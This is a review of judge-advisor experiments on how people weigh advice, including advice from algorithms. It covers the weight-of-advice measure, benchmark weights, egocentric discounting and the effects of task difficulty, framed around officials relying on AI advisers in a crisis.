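# Advice-Taking under Time Pressure and Officials' Reliance on AI Advisers in a Crisis

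## How judge-advisor experiments measure the influence of advice

Advice-taking research, a field within the psychology of judgment, studies how people revise an opinion after learning what someone else thinks, and whether the revision makes them more accurate. Participants in most of its experiments answer simple questions, such as the distance between two cities, and they usually move less towards the advice than they should. Ministers, military commanders and other officials routinely make decisions based on advice, some of which now comes from AI systems. One worry is that an official who discounts a machine's advice in ordinary times might come to depend on it in a crisis, when the decision is hard, time is short, the stakes are high and the advice sounds confident. Testing that worry requires measuring how much influence a piece of advice had and how much it should have had.

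### First judgment, advice, final judgment

Sniezek and Buckley (1995) introduced the standard experiment, the judge-advisor system, in *Cueing and Cognitive Conflict in Judge-Advisor Decision Making*. The "judge" is the person in the experiment who makes the decision. The adviser is the other participant, group or algorithm that supplies a second judgment.

The experiment has three steps. The judge first estimates an unknown quantity alone, then sees an estimate that the adviser made independently. Finally, the judge gives a second estimate, which may repeat the first, match the advice, fall between the two or fall outside that range. The judge usually sees the advice only as a number on a screen, without any argument or explanation. Often there is no live adviser. The thesis chapter *General method* describes experiments in which a computer generates all the advice, so the experimenter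 can control how good it is and how far it falls from the judge's first estimate.

Judge-advisor experiments measure the influence of advice by how far it moves a judge from a first judgment. Without that first judgment, if a judge answers 230 after seeing advice of 300, the advice may have raised the estimate from 200, or the judge may have thought 230 all along. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on people's use of AI advice and found that 20 collected a judgment before showing the advice. Four used a design that showed the advice from the start (some papers did both), which leaves researchers unable to measure how far the judge moved. The same problem arises when an official reads an AI system's recommendation before forming a view.

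With a first judgment on record, the weight of advice is the share of the distance from first judgment to advice that the judge moves:

weight of advice = (final − first) / (advice − first)

Suppose the judge first estimates 200, sees advice of 300 and settles on 230. The judge has moved 30 of the 100 units toward the advice, so the weight is 0.30. The weight is 0 if the judge ignores the advice and 1 if the judge adopts it. Rearranging the formula shows that the final judgment is a weighted average of the two opinions: 0.30 × 300 + 0.70 × 200 = 230. Himmelstein and Budescu (2022), in *Decline, Adopt, or Compromise*, write that the average weight in such experiments is commonly 0.2 to 0.3.

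### How much weight advice deserves

Whether 0.30 is too little depends on how accurate the judge and the adviser are. Bednarik and Schultze (2015), in *The effectiveness of imperfect weighting in advice taking*, work out the best possible weight under two assumptions: neither party leans systematically high or low, and their errors are independent of each other. Call the judge's error variance (the average squared distance from the truth) J, and the adviser's A. If the judge gives the advice a weight of w, the error variance of the final judgment is

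(1 − w)² × J + w² × A

This sum is smallest where its slope with respect to w is zero, that is, where (1 − w) × J = w × A. Solving for w gives the benchmark weight:

benchmark weight = J / (J + A)

The judge's error variance is in the numerator because a less accurate judge should give more weight to advice. The benchmark is 0.50 if the judge and adviser are equally accurate, and 0.75 if the judge's error variance is 3 and the adviser's is 1. As long as both make some error, the benchmark stays strictly between 0 and 1, since even the less accurate of two independent estimates carries some information.

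The error variances that follow from the formula show what is at stake in getting the weight right:

| What the judge does | Equally accurate (J = 1, A = 1) | Adviser more accurate (J = 3, A = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first judgment (weight 0) | 1.00 | 3.00 |
| Moves 30 percent (weight 0.30) | 0.58 | 1.56 |
| Takes the average (weight 0.50) | 0.50 | 1.00 |
| Uses the benchmark weight | 0.50 | 0.75 |
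| Adopts the advice (weight 1) | 1.00 | 1.00 |

When the judge and adviser are equally accurate, moving 30 percent of the way toward the advice already secures most of the available gain, so ordinary discounting adds fairly little error. It adds more as the adviser gets better. In the right-hand column, a weight of 0.30 leaves the judge with about twice the error variance that the benchmark weight would.

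The formula can also be used to infer what judges believe about their advisers from the weight they give the advice. Bednarik and Schultze allow for judges who misjudge the difference in ability. Judges who are no better than their advisers, but believe that the advisers' error variance is three times as large as their own, will give the advice a weight of 0.25, which is close to the observed averages.

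Both assumptions can fail. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel (2012) treat an estimate as the sum of the truth, a random error and a constant bias. Combining opinions reduces the random error, but no choice of weight will remove a bias that judge and adviser share. Their errors can also be correlated. An official and an AI system working from the same faulty intelligence report will tend to err in the same direction, so the second opinion adds less than the formula implies. If c is the covariance of the two errors, the best weight on the advice becomes (J − c) / (J + A − 2c). With J = 3, A = 1 and c = 1, that weight is 1, which means the judge should adopt the adviser's estimate.

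The benchmark separates reliance from dependence, which everyday language often treats as the same thing. Reliance is any use of advice in the final judgment, warranted or not. Dependence means giving advice more than its benchmark weight, or a weight that no longer varies with its quality. A weight of 0.60 is too low when the benchmark is 0.75, but it is dependence when the benchmark is 0.50. A judge who gives a weight of 0.50 both to an adviser who deserves 0.75 and to one who deserves 0.25 matches the benchmark on average, but is still dependent because the weight doesn't vary with the quality of the advice.

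A high weight on advice does not by itself establish dependence. It must be compared with the benchmark, which is calculated from the past errors of both judge and advisor. Those errors are easy to record for estimates of the distance between cities, but a record rarely exists for judgments about whether a neighbouring state is about to invade. This limits what anyone can say about dependence among real officials.

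### What an average weight hides

Experiments usually report the mean weight across many judges and trials. A mean of 0.30 arises if every judge moves 30 percent of the way toward the advice, or if 30 percent of judges adopt it outright and the rest ignore it.

When judge and adviser are equally accurate, the first group cuts its error variance from 1 to 0.58. The second group gains nothing, because each member ends with one person's estimate, either their own or the adviser's. The average weight of 0.30 suggests that the second group discounts advice, but three in ten of its judges rely on it entirely, giving it a weight of 1 when the best weight is 0.50.

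Researchers call the second pattern choosing and contrast it with averaging, in which the judge combines the two opinions. Bednarik and Schultze calculate that choosing beats a plain average once one party's error variance is more than three times the other's, provided the judge picks the better estimate. Picking the worse one hurts accuracy because it discards the better opinion entirely, whereas a weighted average always keeps some of it.

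Judges sometimes choose one estimate and sometimes combine the two. In four experiments by Soll and Larrick, which Bednarik and Schultze summarise, judges chose one of the two estimates close to half the time, took the plain average about a fifth of the time and used some other weighting in the remaining 30 percent or so. The distribution of weights on advice typically has three peaks, at 0, at 1 and in between. Himmelstein and Budescu point out that the peak at 0 lowers the mean, so a low mean may result more from judges keeping their original estimates than from judges making small adjustments.

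One model of advice-taking has two stages. The judge first declines the advice, adopts it or compromises. A judge who compromises then chooses how much weight to give the advice, between 0 and 1. Because declining is a weight of 0 and adopting is a weight of 1, the mean weight is the share of judges who adopt, plus the share who compromise multiplied by their average weight. For example, if 40 percent decline, 10 percent adopt and 50 percent compromise at an average weight of 0.40, the mean is 0.10 + 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.30.

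Suppose pressure raises that mean to 0.50. Compromisers could be moving further, from 0.40 to 0.80, or half of the decliners could have become adopters, so that 30 percent of judges now adopt the adviser's answer in full. If a study reports only the two means, readers cannot tell which change occurred, and the two are quite different for an official with an AI adviser. Himmelstein and Budescu describe the first stage as a low-effort decision and the second as a high-effort one. The model does not test this interpretation, but it gives a reason to expect that pressure might affect the two stages differently.

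The largest application of the model so far is a 2026 meta-analysis by Helmer, Ventura and colleagues, *When and Why Advice-Taking Strategies Differ*, which pools more than 100,000 observations from 49 judge-advisor studies. Compromise was the most common response overall, and full adoption was fairly rare. This is closer to Soll and Larrick's figures than it may seem, because "compromise" covers both the plain average and every other weighting. Responses varied widely across studies and participants, though, and in some studies judges declined advice more often than they compromised. It is therefore inaccurate to describe the typical judge as always moving 30 percent of the way towards the advice.

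Splitting the mean can also change the explanation for a known difference. Schultze and Chen (2025), in *The development of a task to study advice taking across nations*, found that Chinese participants relied on advice more than German participants did, and traced the gap to the Chinese participants' greater preference for averaging. Himmelstein and Budescu reanalysed an experiment in which people gave extra weight to advice from an algorithm, and found that the extra weight came from the first stage, where people were more likely to adopt such advice outright.

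### Yes-or-no decisions

Many decisions in a crisis, such as whether to order an evacuation, have no middle option, so a judge cannot move partway toward the advice. For such tasks, researchers use the switching rate, the share of cases in which the judge changes the answer after advice.

The switching rate depends on which cases are in the denominator. Suppose a judge decides 100 cases, the adviser disagrees with the judge's first answer in 40, and the judge switches to the adviser's answer in 10 of those. The switching rate is 10 percent of all cases but 25 percent of the cases with a disagreement. Raees and Papangelis use the second version. They also describe an agreement fraction, the share of final decisions that match the adviser's. In this example it is 70 percent, and 60 of those 70 points come from cases in which the judge and the adviser agreed before any advice appeared.

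Neither number shows whether the judge was right to switch. Suppose the adviser is right in 25 of the 40 disagreements and the judge is right in the other 15. The ten switches could all fall among the 25 and correct mistakes, or all fall among the 15 and introduce them, and the switching rate would be 25 percent either way. For this reason, a growing number of experiments with AI advisers report two further rates, which Raees and Papangelis credit to Schemmer and colleagues: how often people switch when they were wrong and the AI was right, and how often they keep their answer when they were right and the AI was wrong.

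The benchmark also changes in a yes-or-no task. A judge who cannot tell which disagreements the adviser has right does best by siding with the adviser every time, which gives 25 correct answers out of 40. Switching less often, at random, does worse. Complete deference can therefore be the best available policy, even though it means accepting 15 wrong answers. This makes accepting some wrong advice weak evidence of automation bias, which means following a machine's wrong output when one's own judgment or the evidence should have prevailed. That definition applies only if the judge had something better to go on.

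### Where the measures break down

The weight of advice has no upper or lower limit. A judge who starts at 40, sees advice of 60 and ends at 35 has moved away from the advice, and the weight is −0.25. If the judge ends at 70 instead, they have overshot the advice, and the weight is 1.5. Researchers often change negative weights to 0 and weights above 1 to 1, or drop them, which can shift the mean.

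Another solution is a normalised index, which always lies between 0 and 1:

|final − first| / (|final − advice| + |final − first|)

When the final judgment falls between the first judgment and the advice, the index equals the weight of advice. Outside that range, the index is misleading. The judge who went from 40 to 35, away from advice of 60, scores 5 / (25 + 5) = 0.17, which wrongly suggests some reliance on the advice. The judge who overshot to 70 scores 0.75, the same as a judge who moved only three-quarters of the way to the advice.

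Rosbach, Kießig and colleagues (2024), in *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right*, used this index with 28 pathology experts, who estimated the percentage of tumour cells in 20 tissue images. The experts first judged the images alone, then judged them again two weeks later with an AI system's estimate on the screen. Rosbach and colleagues use the term "relative dependence" on the AI, but the index measures reliance because it does not include a benchmark.

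The two-week gap also makes the index harder to interpret, because experts who look at an image twice rarely give the same number both times. Suppose an expert who ignores the AI reads 40 percent the first time and sees an AI estimate of 55 the second time. If the second reading happens to be ten points higher, the index is 0.67. If it is ten points lower, the index is 0.29. Over many such images, this expert would average about 0.48, while the signed weight of advice would average zero. The experts in the study averaged 0.52. Other analyses in the paper suggest that the AI did influence them, but the 0.52 does not mean that they moved halfway towards its estimates. The index also rises with the size of the drift. If the readings shifted by five points instead of ten, the expert who ignores the AI would average only 0.27. Anything that makes second judgments more erratic, including haste,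 can therefore raise the index even if no one follows the advice more closely.

Regression avoids some of these problems. In *Mixed-effects regression weights for advice taking and related phenomena*, Rebholz, Biella and Hütter (2024) estimate the weights from a statistical model of many judgments at once instead of calculating a ratio for each trial. Rosbach and colleagues ran this kind of analysis on cases in which the expert's estimates were off by more than five points both before and after advice. When the AI's estimate was within 15 points of the expert's and erred in the same direction, its coefficient was 0.60, compared with 0.25 for the expert's own first estimate. When the AI's estimate was further away, the coefficients were similar, at 0.43 for the AI's estimate and 0.47 for the expert's. The contrast calls for some caution because the first group was selected partly by the direction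 of the final error.

No version of the weight works well when advice confirms what the judge already thought. If the advice equals the first estimate, the formula divides by zero. If the advice is only close to it, a small change can produce an extreme weight. For example, a judge who goes from 200 to 205 after advice of 202 gets a weight of 2.5. Such advice can still affect the judge. Schultze and colleagues (2015), in *Effects of distance between initial estimates and advice on advice utilization*, found that people were much more likely to keep their first opinion when the advice was near it, and that the nearer the advice was, the more it raised their confidence in the final answer. An adviser who repeats an official's view may therefore make the official readier to act on an estimate without changing it.

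## Why people give advice too little weight

Egocentric discounting means giving advice less than its benchmark weight in favour of one's own first judgment. Psychologists have found it in people judging the dates of historical events, the prices of holidays and the direction of dots moving across a screen, but they disagree about its cause, which could affect how the habit responds to time pressure. If people discount advice because they remember good reasons for their own view, a crisis that leaves no time to form a view could remove the discount. If they are generally wary of what other people say, the discount might remain.

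### The founding experiments

In *Taking Advice*, Harvey and Fischer (1997) trained people to a low, medium or high level on a cue-learning task, in which people learn from feedback how a set of clues predicts a quantity. Participants then took a test with advice but no feedback. They moved their estimates about 20 to 30 percent of the way toward the adviser's. The further an adviser's experience exceeded their own, the more advice they took. Even experienced participants took some advice from novices. Harvey and Fischer interpreted this as a reluctance to refuse help altogether, and also proposed that people take advice to share responsibility for important decisions.

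*Advice Taking in Decision Making* (Yaniv and Kleinberger, 2000) presents a theory based on egocentric discounting. Three of its studies measured the weight of advice, and a fourth measured how much people would pay for it. *A meta-analysis of the weight of advice in decision-making* (Bailey, Leon and colleagues, 2022) records that in the first study, 25 students in Israel estimated the dates of historical events and gave advice a mean weight of 0.29. Judges distinguished good advice from poor but discounted both. Advisers' reputations formed quickly and seemed easier to lose than to gain.

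In a follow-up study, *Receiving Other People's Advice* (Yaniv, 2004), 30 students answered 15 questions about dates, then saw each question again with their own answer and an adviser's, and gave a final answer. The computer drew the advice at random from 50 estimates by earlier respondents, so it should have been about as accurate, on average, as the students' own answers. Students earned a small bonus for each final answer that scored better than average. The mean weight of advice was 0.27, and 28 of the 30 students averaged below 0.50.

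One sample question asked when the Suez Canal opened, which was in 1869. The judge's first answer was 1905, and the advice was 1830. A judge who took the plain average would miss by less than two years, while one who gave the advice a weight of 0.27 would answer about 1885, roughly 16 years too late. Averaging works this well only when one estimate is too high and the other too low. Judges cannot know in advance when that will happen, but when it does, discounting the advice loses part of the gain in accuracy.

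### How large the discount is

Bailey and colleagues pooled 346 results from 129 datasets, covering 17,296 people. The overall weight of advice was 0.39, higher than the 0.2 to 0.3 researchers usually quote. The true figure is probably somewhat lower. Statistical checks suggested that studies with low weights were missing from the published record, and many experiments change negative weights to 0, which raises the average.

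The average also depended on what judges knew about the adviser. They moved 32 percent of the way toward the advice when the adviser's description suggested low quality, 37 percent when it was neutral and 48 percent when it suggested high quality, as with experts. Correcting for missing studies lowered these figures to 29, 36 and 41 percent. The difference between low and neutral was small, and it was reliable in some of the paper's analyses but not in others.

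After Bailey and colleagues accounted for other factors, only the description of the adviser predicted the overall weight judges gave to advice. Judges' age, gender and national culture made no detectable difference. The advice's accuracy did predict its weight when tested alone, but they left it out of the joint analysis because they could code it for only 35 percent of the results. The meta-analysis therefore shows that the description of the adviser matters, but not that it matters more than accuracy.

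When the adviser was described neutrally, judges moved 35 percent of the way toward the advice on questions with a definite answer and 55 percent on subjective or uncertain ones, such as sales forecasts. Many official judgments are also forecasts, so studies that ask about city distances and historical dates may exaggerate how much officials would discount an adviser they knew little about.

The right weight for advice depends on how accurate the adviser is. An expert whose error variance is a third of the judge's should get 75 percent, and a novice whose error variance is three times the judge's should get 25 percent. Judges in the meta-analysis gave high-quality advisers a weight of 48 percent. Against these benchmarks, they would give the expert far too little weight and the novice slightly too much. Not all of the experiments involved differences this large, but the comparison suggests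 that judges, besides giving advice too little weight on average, vary the weight too little with the adviser's quality.

### Access to one's own reasons

Yaniv argues that people give advice too little weight because they know the reasoning behind their own estimate but usually see none of the adviser's. If they weigh an opinion by the evidence they can recall for it, they will tend to favor their own. In support, Yaniv found that more knowledgeable people discounted advice more. But better-informed people should give the same advice less weight anyway, so this finding is only weak support for the explanation.

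Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2018), in *Vigilant conservatism in evaluating communicated information*, devised a more direct test. Participants estimated life expectancy in eight countries, then saw each of their answers next to what the experimenters described as another participant's. On some questions, the experimenters secretly labelled the participant's real first answer as advice and presented a different number as the participant's own.

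If remembered reasons drive discounting, people should favour the "advice" on these questions, because their reasons support it. The weight should then rise above 0.50. It stayed below that level in all four experiments:

| What participants saw as their own answer on swapped questions | Weight of advice, ordinary questions | Weight of advice, swapped questions |
|---|---|---|
| An arbitrary number | 0.23 | 0.39 |
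| Their answer to another question | 0.20 | 0.26 |
| The same, with both numbers on the screen lowered by one | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| The same again, with instructions to answer quickly | 0.16 | 0.22 |

These averages exclude the 16 to 32 percent of participants in each experiment who said afterwards that they had noticed a change. The experimenters told the rest that a number they had never given for that country was their own estimate, and for that reason alone they preferred it to the one they had given a few minutes earlier.

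In the first three experiments, people gave more weight to their own disguised answer than to ordinary advice. Trouche and colleagues attribute this to repetition, since people tend to find a statement more believable when they have seen it before. Some memory of their original reasons could also have contributed. People may have few reasons for a guess at Brazil's life expectancy, so the result is less informative about judges who have spent weeks building a case.

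In a modified version of the theory, people invent reasons for whatever they take to be their own view, which would explain why they defended the substituted numbers. But inventing reasons takes time, so the instruction to answer quickly should have reduced discounting, and it did not. The instruction shortened responses by only about a second, however, from 6.3 to 5.4 seconds, which may have left enough time to invent a reason. People who took longer to answer did not discount more, which also counts against this version.

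### Belief in one's own superiority

People often overrate their own abilities, and the benchmark formula shows how this alone could lead them to discount advice. But Trouche and colleagues cite work by Soll and Mannes in which judges overrated themselves relative to their advisers, and this did not fully explain why they discounted advice.

*Adaptive yet suboptimal integration of advice in decision-making* (Zonca, Giampino and colleagues, 2026) provides the strongest evidence against superiority as a full explanation. Its 89 participants watched a cloud of moving dots for half a second, estimated the direction of movement and said how confident they were. They then saw an artificial adviser's estimate and confidence, gave a final answer and learned the true direction. Each participant worked in turn with seven advisers modelled on their own performance. One adviser was 20 percentage points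 more accurate than the participant and one was 20 points less accurate. Others matched the participant's accuracy but differed in how they expressed confidence.

In the first experiment, participants had to learn from feedback how accurate each adviser was. The advisers were as accurate as the participants on average, so the mean weight on advice should have been about 0.50, but it was 0.36. Participants estimated their own accuracy at 55 percent and the advisers' at 56 percent. Both estimates were about ten points too high, but there was no sign that participants thought themselves better than their advisers.

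The second experiment removed most of the remaining doubt about relative ability. Before each round, a screen showed participants how accurate they and the adviser were, and how well each party's confidence matched its performance. Participants gave the advice a mean weight of 0.35. They gave more weight to more accurate advisers, but Zonca and colleagues found that they adjusted far less than in a statistical model of the best possible decisions. Showing participants this information did not noticeably bring their overall use of advice closer to that model.

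Beliefs about ability may still add to discounting in other settings, especially where feedback is rare and people can keep flattering views of themselves. *Why Does Advice Discounting Occur?* (2018) proposes a related account, in which people discount advice because they are confident in their own judgment and have little trust in the adviser. A person can distrust an unknown adviser without believing they are better at the task. Distrust explains the dots experiments less convincingly, because participants could check the adviser against the right answer after every trial.

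### Anchoring on the first judgment

Anchoring is the tendency to start from a number and adjust too little from it. *Algorithm-based advice taking and clinical judgement* (2022) lists both anchoring and unequal access to reasons as explanations and notes that they can operate together. On the anchoring account, the judge's final estimate stays too close to the first, whatever the judge believes about the adviser.

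Trouche and colleagues object that anchoring usually fades quickly, whereas judges discount advice even after doing other tasks in between. They also describe an experiment by Harvey and Harries in which judges combined forecasts from four advisers. One of the four was sometimes the judge's own earlier forecast, and the experimenters labelled it, truly or falsely, as the judge's or someone else's. Judges gave it extra weight if it either really was theirs or was labelled as theirs. Anchoring does not easily explain why a label alone would add weight to one of four numbers. It could still have contributed to the life-expectancy results, since participants may have anchored on the number they believed was theirs.

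If forming a first opinion makes people give advice too little weight, preventing them from forming one should help. Yaniv and Choshen-Hillel tested this in *Exploiting the Wisdom of Others to Make Better Decisions* by asking students to estimate the calories in various foods. One group knew the food, gave a first estimate and then saw five other people's estimates. The other group saw six estimates for a food identified only by a letter, such as "D", so they had no basis for their own opinion.

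The students who didn't know the food were more accurate, with an average error of 66 calories compared with 76 for those who knew it. The informed students kept their own first estimate about half the time. The uninformed students adopted the first estimate on their list in only 12 percent of cases and weighted the six estimates fairly evenly, but they were less confident in their answers. A simple average of the six estimates would have been more accurate than either group, with an error of about 55 calories.

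In a second study, the informed group saw the advice without first giving an estimate, and their error was again 76. Knowing the food was apparently enough for them to form a private opinion and favour the advice that agreed with it. An official who knows enough about a subject to have a view may therefore still discount an AI system's recommendation, even after reading it before writing anything down. An official facing something completely unfamiliar is more like the students who saw only a letter.

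### How far the advice is from the first judgment

Yaniv also reported that people give advice less weight the further it is from their own estimate. He drew the idea from research on attitude change, in which people tend to dismiss messages that differ too much from what they already think. If a traveller believes a town is 10 miles away, an adviser who says 15 may prompt a small correction, but one who says 80 makes the traveller wonder whose estimate is badly wrong.

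His experiments sorted advice only as near, intermediate or far, so they could not show how its weight changed within each category. Schultze and colleagues instead varied the distance between the advice and the judge's first estimate from 5 to 75 percent of that estimate, in steps of five percentage points. In their first experiment, 27 students estimated distances between European capitals, with advice from someone who had supposedly ranked seventh out of 100. The students gave little weight to very near advice. The weight rose steeply as the advice got further from their estimates, then fell slowly. A second experiment, on the calories in food, found the same pattern.

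When the advice was nearest, people left their answer alone in about 80 percent of cases. They may not have thought a difference of 5 percent was worth correcting. Ignoring such close advice does little harm, because following it would barely have changed their answer. But it can lower an experiment's mean weight on advice as much as dismissing valuable advice does, so two studies can report different amounts of discounting merely because their advice fell at different distances from people's initial answers.

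People gave somewhat less weight to advice that was far from their own estimates, but that advice still moved their estimates more. Suppose a judge gives a weight of 0.40 to advice that differs from her estimate by 100 km, and 0.30 to advice that differs by 300 km. The first moves her estimate by 40 km and the second by 90 km. Schultze and colleagues found that estimates moved steadily more as the advice got farther away, which does not fit a theory in which people reject distant opinions outright. Distance helps explain why discounting varies, but not why the average weight is below the benchmark.

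### When discounting is an error

Discounting advice reduces people's accuracy more when the adviser is more accurate. In the first dots experiment, participants' final accuracy was 4 percentage points below the best achievable when the adviser matched them in every respect, and 12 points below it when the adviser was more accurate. The benchmark formula predicts the same pattern.

Outside the laboratory, advisers may have their own interests. Trouche and colleagues argue that people evolved to be wary of what others tell them, and that this makes it sensible to favour one's own view by default, which they call vigilant conservatism. Evidence that an adviser is competent and honest can overcome this default, as can good arguments. Most judge-advisor experiments give participants no arguments, which may be one reason participants discount advice so much.

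Jaquiery's thesis chapter *Sensitivity of advice-taking to context* uses computer simulations to test whether such a default could evolve. Each population has 1,000 agents and runs for 100 generations. In each generation, the agents make 60 decisions and then reproduce. Every agent combines its own estimate with another agent's advice, using a fixed weight inherited from its parent. Agents that make smaller errors are more likely to leave offspring, and an offspring's weight occasionally differs slightly from its parent's. When advice is honest and as good as the agent's own estimate, populations evolve toward equal weighting, as the benchmark predicts.

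Jaquiery then changed the advice in three ways:

- Some advice was deliberately misleading. An extreme falsehood in fewer than one case in a hundred was enough to bring the weight of advice down to the 0.2 to 0.3 that experiments usually find.
- Advice was noisier than the agent's own estimate, because the adviser was less skilled or took less care. About 30 percent of extra noise had a similar effect.
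- Half of the agents exaggerated their confidence, and every agent interpreted advice as if others expressed confidence the way it did. Discounting emerged even though all advisers were honest and no group was more skilled than the other.

The simulations show that discounting advice can help, but their numbers are a weak guide to how much discounting is justified. The misleading advice was so extreme that a real person might have spotted it, and Jaquiery notes that more plausible deception would have to be more common to have the same effect. The result for noisy advice also favours discounting more than the benchmark formula does. Under that formula, an adviser whose typical error is 30 percent larger than the judge's should get a weight of about 0.37, and the error would have to be about 73 percent larger to justify a weight of 0.25.

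The agents also cannot learn which advisers are reliable, whereas people can. In another chapter, *Behavioural responses to advice contexts*, Jaquiery suggests that evolution and culture may have given people a default expectation, unchanged by experience within a single situation, that their own information is the better guide. That would fit the dots experiments, where discounting persisted despite feedback and full disclosure. It would also mean that discounting advice can be sensible in general but a mistake with a particular adviser whose record is known.

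Caution cannot explain why people use advice they know is worthless. In another four experiments, judges moved their estimates toward advice even after experimenters told them it was useless, and a random number still had some influence. The effect remained after the analysis accounted for any intentional use of the advice, which suggests that the advice itself acted as an anchor. The benchmark weight for a random number is 0, so any higher weight counts as dependence. The same person can therefore discount an expert and depend on a worthless source, even without a crisis.

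## Whether people take more advice on hard tasks

If people discount advice because they trust their own first judgment, they should discount it less when a hard task makes them doubt that judgment. Some psychologists go further and claim that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks. Officials in a crisis would judge better if they discounted advice less, but giving it too much weight would make them dependent on it.

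### The claim that difficulty reverses the bias

The stronger claim, that people "overweight advice on difficult tasks and underweight advice on easy tasks", comes from two experiments that Gino and Moore reported in *Effects of task difficulty on use of advice* (2007). The quotation is from an earlier working paper, *Effects of Task Difficulty on Use of Advice* (2006). The pattern held whether people received the advice automatically or had to seek it out.

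*The joint influence of Task Difficulty and Performance Feedback on Advice Utilization* (Wulf, 2020) describes Gino and Moore's procedure. Participants guessed people's weights from photographs and earned $10, plus up to $20 more for accurate guesses. Each photograph appeared in two consecutive rounds, first alone and then with advice, which was the guess of a randomly chosen earlier participant. Gino and Moore blurred some of the photographs to make the task harder. They also asked for a 90 percent confidence interval, a range that the participant thought had a 90 percent chance of containing the right answer.

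In the first experiment the advice appeared automatically, which might have suggested to participants that the experimenters thought it useful. In the second, participants had to press a button to see it. In both, they were less confident about the blurred photographs and gave more weight to advice on them. Wulf reports that blurring made no considerable difference to participants' willingness to press the button, but Kämmer, Choshen-Hillel and colleagues (2023), in *A Systematic Review of Empirical Studies on Advice-Based Decisions*, cite the paper as evidence that people seek more advice on difficult tasks.

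Gino and Moore thought that the weight should not have changed, because the adviser had faced the same task. A blurred photograph hampers the adviser as much as the judge, so both error variances in the benchmark formula, J / (J + A), grow by the same factor and the result stays at 0.50. The result is the same even if blurring also pushes both people towards the same wrong guess, because the formula for correlated errors, (J − c) / (J + A − 2c), gives 0.50 whenever J and A are equal.

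Judges do have more to gain from using the advice when the photograph is blurred. If blurring raises both error variances from 1 to 4, averaging the two estimates lowers the error variance by 2 instead of 0.5. But the best weight to give the advice is the same as on an easy photograph.

### Doubts about the data

Many Co-Authors, a website where Francesca Gino's co-authors record who collected and held the data for their joint papers, has a page on these experiments. In a statement dated November 25, 2024, Don Moore writes that he believes Gino collected, entered and analysed the data. He says he never had the raw data from either experiment and does not have the data needed to reproduce the results. He also says that a replication failed to confirm the results, and that he is unsure whether the paper's claims are true or replicable.

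Moore does not accuse Gino of falsifying anything, and his page lists no finding of misconduct about this paper. He also gives no details of the replication's design, sample or results, so the failure to confirm could mean that difficulty had no effect, that it had a smaller one, or that the weight rose without passing 0.50. But one of the paper's two authors no longer vouches for it, so the original experiments are weak evidence for any of its claims.

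The problem extends to reviews that rely on the paper. Kämmer and colleagues reviewed 143 articles and concluded that people give advice more weight when an estimation task is harder or more complex. They cite four papers for this, two of them co-written by Gino. Other researchers cite a 2009 paper by Gino, Shang and Croson for the same effect, and Many Co-Authors also has a page on its data. The effect therefore has less independent support than the number of citations suggests.

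### Independent evidence on difficulty

Kämmer and colleagues also cite a 2020 article by Ache, Rader and Hütter, who summarise it for the Society for Personality and Social Psychology in *Sometimes we should ignore advice*. People answered trivia-style questions, such as the distance between two cities or the calories in a food, with advice from another participant. The researchers also asked the advisers how much they wanted people to use their advice. On easy questions, people used it less than the advisers wanted. On hard questions, people moved halfway towards the advice, while the advisers wanted them to move about a quarter of the way.

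This resembles the reversal that Gino and Moore reported, but Ache and colleagues compare the weight judges gave advice with the weight advisers wanted, not with the weight that would make the answer most accurate. If adviser and judge were about equally good at the hard questions, judges were right to move halfway toward the advice, and the advisers were asking for too little. Advisers who find a question hard may overlook that the judge finds it hard too. The experiment is therefore evidence that people give advice more weight on hard questions, but it gives little reason to think that they give it too much.

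The largest body of independent evidence comes from three online experiments with about 1,500 people, for which the researchers registered their plans in advance. Bogert, Schecter and Watson (2021), in *Humans rely more on algorithms than social influence*, showed each participant ten photographs of crowds of 15 to 5,000 people and asked how many people were in each. Each easy picture was one quarter of a hard picture, enlarged to the same size. After a first guess, participants saw advice labelled either as the output of an algorithm trained on 5,000 images or as the average guess of 5,000 other people. In the first two experiments, the advice was always the correct number under both labels.

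In the first experiment, the weight of advice was 0.15 higher on hard pictures than on easy ones. For someone who guesses 600 and sees advice of 1,000, that increase would move the final estimate 60 people closer to the advice. The rise was about 0.13 for advice labelled as the crowd's and 0.17 for advice labelled as the algorithm's. Most of the effect of difficulty was common to both labels, although Bogert and colleagues emphasise the difference between them. That difference was between 0.036 and 0.038 in all three experiments. They note that earlier experiments by other researchers had found no such difference or the opposite one.

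These results cannot show that people give advice too much weight on hard tasks. The advice was always right, so its error variance was zero and the benchmark weight was 1 for both easy and hard pictures. Anyone who moved further towards the advice became more accurate. Participants did not know that the advice was perfect, but they had grounds to think that its accuracy would fall less than their own on the hard pictures. Counting thousands of people by eye is much harder than counting 15, whereas an algorithm or an average of 5,000 guesses might be accurate for both. If so, participants were right to give the advice more weight on the hard pictures.

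Part of the rise may also come from how far the advice was from the first guess. People guess more accurately on easy pictures, so correct advice tends to be closer to their first guess, and Schultze and colleagues found that people usually keep their answer when advice is very close to it. Bogert and colleagues adjust for accuracy, but they measure it by each participant's rank among everyone who saw the same picture. This measure cannot capture the difference in accuracy between easy and hard pictures, because the middle-ranked participant on each picture gets the same rank, however far off their guess was.

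The third experiment is more informative about dependence. On half of the pictures, the advice was twice the correct number. Overall, participants weighted good advice about 0.11 more than bad advice, and they penalised bad advice slightly more when it was labelled as coming from an algorithm. The gap between good and bad advice changed with difficulty (coefficient −0.146). Bogert and colleagues do not state the direction of this change, only that participants were sensitive to difficulty and quality together. Their methods code accurate advice as 1, so the coefficient means that the extra weight for good advice shrank to roughly zero on hard pictures.

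If that reading is correct, people could tell good advice from bad on the easy pictures but not on the hard ones. This is plausible because anyone can see that a picture of 15 people does not show 30, but few can tell a crowd of 2,000 from one of 4,000. Being unable to tell good advice from bad on the hard pictures would be dependence, even if the average weight on advice stayed below the benchmark. The result needs a direct test, because the experiment was designed to compare algorithms with crowds, and all its bad advice was wrong by the same proportion and in the same direction.

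### The judge's own confidence

Judges might give advice more weight on hard tasks because they are less sure of themselves. Kämmer and colleagues call the judge's confidence perhaps the most important cognitive influence on the use of advice, and report that in many studies confident people took less of it. *Seeking advice* connects this with the theory that people discount advice because they have access to their own reasons. Someone who knows little about a subject, or finds the question hard, has fewer reasons to weigh against the advice. The students who knew a food only by a letter are an extreme case.

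Confidence and accuracy often move together, so it is hard to tell which of them changes the weight people give to advice. In *Taking Advice*, for example, the inexperienced judges who took more advice were probably both less accurate and less confident. *Advice taking when the stakes are high* (2025) studied a television game show and has the same problem. Contestants who had won a larger share of their previous rounds gave advice less weight, but they may have been better at the game, or success may have made them more confident.

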